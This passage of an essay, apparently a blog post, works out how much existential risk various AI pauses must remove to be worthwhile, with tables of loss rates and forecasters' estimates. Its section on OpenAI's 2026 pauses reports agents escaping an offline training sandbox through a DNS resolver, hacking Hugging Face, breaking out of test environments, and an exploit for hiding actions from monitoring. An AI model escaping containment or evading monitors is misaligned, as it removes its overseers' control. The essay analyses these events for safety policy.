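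A sceptic replied that no measure could easily remove ten percentage points from a risk that was not much higher than 10%. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from different starting estimates of the risk. If two people both believe that a five-year pause would halve the risk, someone who starts at 50% expects it to remove 25 points, while someone who starts at 2% expects it to remove only one. If each year of delay must remove 0.7 points to be worthwhile, a five-year pause must remove about 3.5, so the second person should reject it.

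Others doubt that a pause would reduce the risk even in relative terms. The participant in the LessWrong exchange who put the common-sense rate closer to one point a year thought that even a long and well-timed delay would reduce existential risk by a tiny amount at most, but admitted giving little support for this. A similar view is that a global pause would mostly postpone the use of AI without making it much safer. If so, a pause would be justified only if the total loss from delay were close to the loss of galaxies alone.

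Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. In the intermediate plans, the US government secures one to three years for safety work, or a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months. The best plan also has far more investment and political support than the worst, so the 68-point difference is not due to the ten-year delay alone.

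The second estimate comes from Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. In the project's scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI under current racing conditions. With the slowdown, he still puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. If he regards these as the same kind of outcome, the plan removes at least 35 percentage points of risk, or 3.5 for each year of delay. As with Greenblatt's figures, some of that reduction would come from other measures, such as making companies publish their research.

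| Estimate | Comparison | Reduction in risk | Average per year, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics on LessWrong | Long global pause | Tiny | Close to 0 |
| LessWrong commenter | Well-timed five-year pause | Half, or 10 points from 20% | 2 |
| Elverlin | Five-year delay | About 10 points | 2 |
| Kokotajlo | Race or ten-year slowdown | At least 35 points | At least 3.5, with other measures |
| Greenblatt | Almost no effort or ten years of cooperation | 68 points | 6.8, with other measures |
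| Another LessWrong user | One-year pause at the arrival of advanced AI | At least 10 points | At least 10 |

Most of the high figures come from people who already worry about AI, and several gave theirs in passing. Agreement among these people is weak evidence because they read each other's work and share many assumptions, but the sceptics' figures are no better supported.

The averages also don't show how much risk the last year of each pause would remove. Suppose Kokotajlo's risk fell from 50% to 15% by the same proportion each year. The tenth year would still remove about two percentage points, and if a year of delay had to remove at least 0.7 points to be worthwhile, the best wait would be about 18 years. If most of the reduction came in the first two years, the same drop over ten years could justify a much shorter pause. One LessWrong participant described an effort to survey respected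 researchers about how likely success would be after different numbers of years spent on safety at the critical stage, which would show how much each year adds as well as the total.

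## Required risk reduction for actual and proposed AI pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training for weeks in 2026. If each year of delay loses 0.7% of the future's value (roughly the share of living people who die each year), OpenAI's 11-day pause had to lower existential risk by about 0.02 percentage points to be worthwhile. Campaigners have proposed pauses ranging from six months to permanent. A five-year pause would have to lower the risk by about 3.5 points.

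### OpenAI's pauses

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent got onto the internet while training on a search task that it was supposed to do offline, using a stored copy of the web. The agent could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools.

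The pause was meant to make OpenAI's systems more secure. According to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, before the pause could end. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted at most 11 days, because the company decided on it some time after stopping the first run.

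OpenAI had already paused once that summer, after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on the models the company was preparing to release. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, pending more evidence from smaller runs that the models behaved as intended.

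At a loss of 0.7% a year, the two pauses together had to remove about 0.05 percentage points of existential risk to be worthwhile. The September pause had to remove 0.02 of those points, or about one chance in 5,000. Suppose the holes in OpenAI's containment had a 0.1% chance of eventually leading to an existential catastrophe. The pause was then worthwhile if it removed at least a fifth of that chance, compared with fixing the holes while training continued. Someone who thinks no 2026 model could have ended humanity would have to justify the pause by its effect on later models, or by more ordinary harms such as attacks on other companies' computers.

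The September escape suggests that the summer pause had removed less danger than OpenAI hoped, and Kahn concludes that the new safeguards were insufficient. The flaws found during the second pause are better evidence that pausing helped, although OpenAI might have found them without stopping training. Outside evaluators had also found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but Reuters reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

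### Anthropic's six weeks

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that the company wanted time to make the model better aligned and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, so the delay will last until it reaches that standard. No incident had prompted the decision.

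Amodei wants companies to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build AI first, that AI has benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely.

### Proposals of a fixed length

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories were to use the time to develop shared safety protocols with outside experts, but they did not pause.

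The five-year pause is more a topic of debate than a formal proposal. Barnett, Elverlin and Colbourn, for example, argued about that length in the discussion of PauseAI. The pause is meant to give researchers time for safety work, and Colbourn would end it only once certain conditions were met.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and co-authors, goes much further. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, so that countries have time to set up international institutions and learn how to control AI.

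The table gives the break-even risk reduction for each pause at four loss rates. One in 5 billion is the rate if delay loses only the most distant galaxies, and one in a billion is the reconstruction of Bostrom's 2003 figure. The 0.1% rate represents an illustrative background hazard, and the 0.7% rate represents the deaths of people now alive. Results for the first two rates are in chances per trillion because they are so small. One percentage point is ten billion chances per trillion.

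| Pause | Length | 1 in 5 billion (chances per trillion) | 1 in a billion (chances per trillion) | 0.1% (percentage points) | 0.7% (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | 6 | 30 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | 2 weeks | 8 | 38 | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | 6 weeks | 23 | 115 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 2023 open letter | 6 months | 100 | 500 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
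| Five-year pause | 5 years | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 20 years | 4,000 | 20,000 | 2 | 14 |
| Delay from 2034 to 2100 | 66 years | 13,000 | 66,000 | 6.6 | 46 |

Each figure is the loss rate multiplied by the length of the pause, which assumes that survival is nearly certain. If the probability of survival is 80%, the shorter pauses need about a fifth less risk reduction. The figures also assume that each pause delays advanced AI by its full length, which is probably wrong for most pauses.

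### How much delay a pause causes

The AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay of only two to three days from Anthropic's six-week pause, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

With two to three days of delay, the break-even reduction at 0.7% a year falls from 0.08 percentage points to about 0.005, about a seventeenth of the figure based on the pause's full length. At 0.1% a year it is less than 0.001 points, and if only galaxies count it is between one and two chances in a trillion.

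Some of the benefit may shrink as well. If Anthropic is relying on extra time for alignment research before dangerous systems arrive, it has gained two or three days. But the benefit of protecting the weights before a more capable model exists depends more on the order of events than on the total delay, so protecting them is useful even if that model's successors arrive on almost the same date as they would have otherwise.

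Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. In that case the delay would make no difference. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, said Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which could both slow the company down and reduce risk by more than the postponed training run does.

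Repeated waits, by contrast, cause more total delay than the length of any one of them. Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop later ones, and Anthropic will try waiting 14 days. During each wait, researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse.

| Measure | Estimate by | Modelled delay | Break-even reduction at 0.1%, in points | At 0.7%, in points |
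|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Lifland | 2 to 3 days | 0.0005 to 0.0008 | 0.004 to 0.006 |
| 14-day wait for each model | Lifland | 4 weeks | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| 14-day wait for each model | Gould and Bostock | 37 days | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 60-day wait for each model | Gould and Bostock | 126 days | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each model | Lifland | 3.5 to 5 months | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

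Lifland's figures for the waiting periods refer to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, and Gould and Bostock's refer to superintelligence. Both assume that the waits continue throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland finds that AI able to do all AI research would arrive only about two weeks later under the 14-day rule, and two months later under the longer one. The two-week experimental rule therefore delays AI several times as much as the six-week postponement of pretraining, provided that Anthropic keeps the rule.

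In an earlier essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. At 0.7% a year, a two-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 1.4 percentage points, or 7% of a 20% risk, so a great reduction would easily be enough. Gould and Bostock point out that his proposals would not delay AI that long. The proposals would delay it by four months, which would need to cut the risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point, but Amodei's claim about a year or two is little evidence of what four months would achieve.

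### Losing the lead

When one company pauses, a competitor may reach advanced AI first. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week pause would usually use up much of a company's lead.

RogerDearnaley supposes, for illustration, that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI first and a 60% chance if another company does. Each percentage point that a pause adds to the chance of another company winning would then add 0.2 points of existential risk. If Anthropic's delay raised that chance by 0.4 points, it would add 0.08 points of risk, which equals the whole break-even reduction for a six-week delay at 0.7% a year. If the real delay is two or three days, a rise of about 0.02 or 0.03 points in that chance would do as much harm as the lost time.

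These odds come from someone sympathetic to Anthropic, and staff at another company might reverse them. If the companies are equally careful, losing the lead adds no risk. But if their odds differ by around 20 points, a company deciding whether to pause alone should worry much more about its competitors than about the benefits it would postpone. RogerDearnaley notes that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by a similar amount that autumn, which would have limited the damage to Anthropic's position.

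The 2023 letter avoided this problem by asking every laboratory to pause. The six-month pause might still have delayed AI by much less than six months, because the letter asked laboratories to stop training the largest systems but not to stop research. The ratio of delay to pause length could have been very different from Lifland's estimate for Anthropic, but if it had been the same, the delay would have been about 11 days. The break-even reduction at 0.7% a year would then have been about 0.02 percentage points instead of 0.35.

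### Long pauses and the limits of multiplication

For pauses of up to five years, multiplying the loss rate by the length gives nearly the right answer, apart from the adjustment for survival. Over longer periods, the yearly losses compound, and the break-even reduction for a survival probability *s*, loss rate *L* and delay *D* becomes

*s* × [1/(1 − *L*)^*D* − 1].

A 20-year delay at 0.7% a year loses about 13% of the future's value. If the survival probability is 80%, the pause must raise it to 92% to make up for this, which means removing 12 percentage points of risk. Multiplying *s*, *L* and *D* gives 11 percentage points.

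The error is small, but the approximation also hides the fact that a pause cannot remove more risk than there is. At 0.7% a year, a 20-year delay would be a net loss at any starting risk below 13%, even if it made AI perfectly safe. At 0.1% a year, that threshold is 2%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could therefore support the 20-year pause in *A Narrow Path* to protect future generations, but not if they considered only people alive today.

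A constant 0.7% is also too low for long delays, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. This matters little over five years, more over 20, and a great deal over 66.

### Waiting from 2034 to 2100

Liron Shapira, who argues for a pause, published a calculation in reply to people who say that pause advocates forget the benefits of AI. He compares launching superintelligence in 2034 with launching it in 2100. He gives the early launch a 50% chance of going well, which he considers generous to optimists, and assumes that 66 more years of research would raise this to 70%.

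He values a good outcome in 2034 at the combined output of a trillion present-day Earths, or about $10^26. For the later launch he subtracts $10^24, or 1%, because billions of people would die or suffer in the meantime. If AI goes wrong, humanity loses a trillion future lives worth a million dollars each. That is only $10^18, too little to affect the result. The expected values are then

0.5 × 10^26 = 5.0 × 10^25 for 2034, and

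0.7 × 0.99 × 10^26 = 6.9 × 10^25 for 2100.

Waiting is almost 40% better. With these inputs, the delay needs to remove only half a percentage point of risk to break even, and Shapira assumes it removes 20 points.

On the total view, if the only loss from delay is galaxies that move out of reach, Shapira's 1% deduction is about 750,000 times too large, because a 66-year delay loses only about one galaxy in 75 million. In this respect, the calculation overstates the case for hurrying.

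But Shapira is wrong to say that no reasonable choice of numbers would change the conclusion. A loss of 1% over 66 years is about 0.015% a year. At 0.1% a year, the delay would have to remove 3.4 percentage points of risk, well below his 20. At 0.7% a year, it would have to remove 29 points, so waiting would be worse than launching in 2034.

For people alive today, even 29 points is too low. About half are over 30 and would be over 100 in 2100, so most would be dead. Raising the chance of success from 50% to 100% would double the value of launching, but a delay that more than half of people would not survive would outweigh that gain. On a narrow person-affecting view, therefore, no improvement in safety could justify waiting until 2100.

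Shapira addresses the argument to anyone who puts the risk at 5% or more. At 5%, research can add at most five points to the chance of success, not 20. With his 1% deduction, the delay would still be worthwhile if it removed about one point, or a fifth of the risk, which seems achievable in 66 years. But with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, it would have to remove 6.5 points, more than the entire risk. The argument therefore fails at the lower end of his range unless the background hazard is smaller.

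A commenter raised this problem of other dangers, pointing out that civilisation might permanently collapse if it never developed greater intelligence. Shapira expected the world to keep improving until 2100 and doubted that a different baseline would affect the result. If the starting risk is 50%, he is right for a hazard of 0.1% a year. The hazard would have to average about 0.5% a year to cancel out his 20 points.

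The same commenter doubted that a universe run by an AI with strange goals would be worth nothing. This objection weakens the case for waiting, but with Shapira's other numbers, launching in 2034 becomes the better choice only if a future under such an AI would be worth at least 95% as much as a good one. The commenter's own range included values that high. Shapira replied that this was the crux of their disagreement, and that someone who thought such an outcome was good could use his formula to conclude that people should hurry.

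### Bans that end on a condition

Some proposals set no length for the pause, so the one-year requirement cannot be multiplied to give a total. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

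Lifland and the AI Futures Project want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. They would prevent anyone from building existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to do it safely, which they think will take many years. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, they would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

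Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strictest proposal. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that their treaty would have no time limit, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity do it safely.

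As with any delay, such a treaty needs to remove less risk if the starting risk is high. Suppose it lasted 30 years, long enough for those geniuses to be born and grow up, with a loss of 0.7% a year. The treaty would need to remove 19 percentage points of risk for someone who thinks AI built today has an 80% chance of going well, but only 1.2 points for someone who puts that chance at 5%, which is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

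If a ban lasts until researchers meet a safety standard, that standard determines its length. The table uses the earlier example, in which the risk starts at 20% and halves every five years. It shows the expected value of waiting to meet different standards, on the same scale as before, where launching today scores 80.

| Ban ends when the risk falls to | Length of ban | Expected value at 0.1% a year | Expected value at 0.7% a year |
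|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 years | 94 | 89 |
| 1% | 22 years | 97 | 85 |
| 0.1% | 38 years | 96 | 76 |
| 0.001% | 71 years | 93 | 61 |

At 0.1% a year, every one of these bans is much better than launching immediately. At 0.7% a year, a ban that lasts until the risk falls to 0.1% is worse than no ban, while one that ends when the risk falls to 5% is close to the best possible. A phrase such as "high confidence" could describe either threshold.

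The table assumes that everyone knows how fast the risk will fall. But a ban with a safety condition lasts longest when safety research is going badly, which is when each additional year achieves least. Multiplying the ban's average length by a loss rate is therefore a poor way to judge whether it is worthwhile.

Suppose a ban begins with the risk at 20%, and two outcomes are equally likely. In the first, research lowers the risk to 1% in five years and the ban ends. In the second, research lowers it to 15% in five years and then stalls, so nobody can meet the safety condition, and the ban continues for a century before people give up and launch anyway. At 0.7% a year, this ban has an expected value of 69, compared with 80 for launching immediately.

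Now suppose people review the ban and end it once another year no longer removes enough risk to make up for the loss. In both cases they launch after five years, at a risk of 1% or 15%, and the expected value rises to 89. The same ban goes from a bad idea to a good one because people can respond to what they learn. This is why the ban needs a stopping rule rather than a single break-even reduction calculated at the start.

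Supporters of a strict ban could object that launching at a 15% risk is what they want to prevent. On the total view, if delay loses only galaxies, they would be right to keep waiting for a breakthrough even if the chance of one each year were tiny. They could also argue that companies eager to launch would understate how much another year of research would achieve, and that a fixed safety standard is harder to manipulate. But someone must also decide when researchers have met a standard such as scientific consensus, and strong public support could appear before AI is safe or still be lacking long after it is.

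*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks for less than any of these bans. In it, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They name no length or end condition for a slowdown. The option to slow down causes no delay until someone uses it, so no risk reduction is needed yet to break even.
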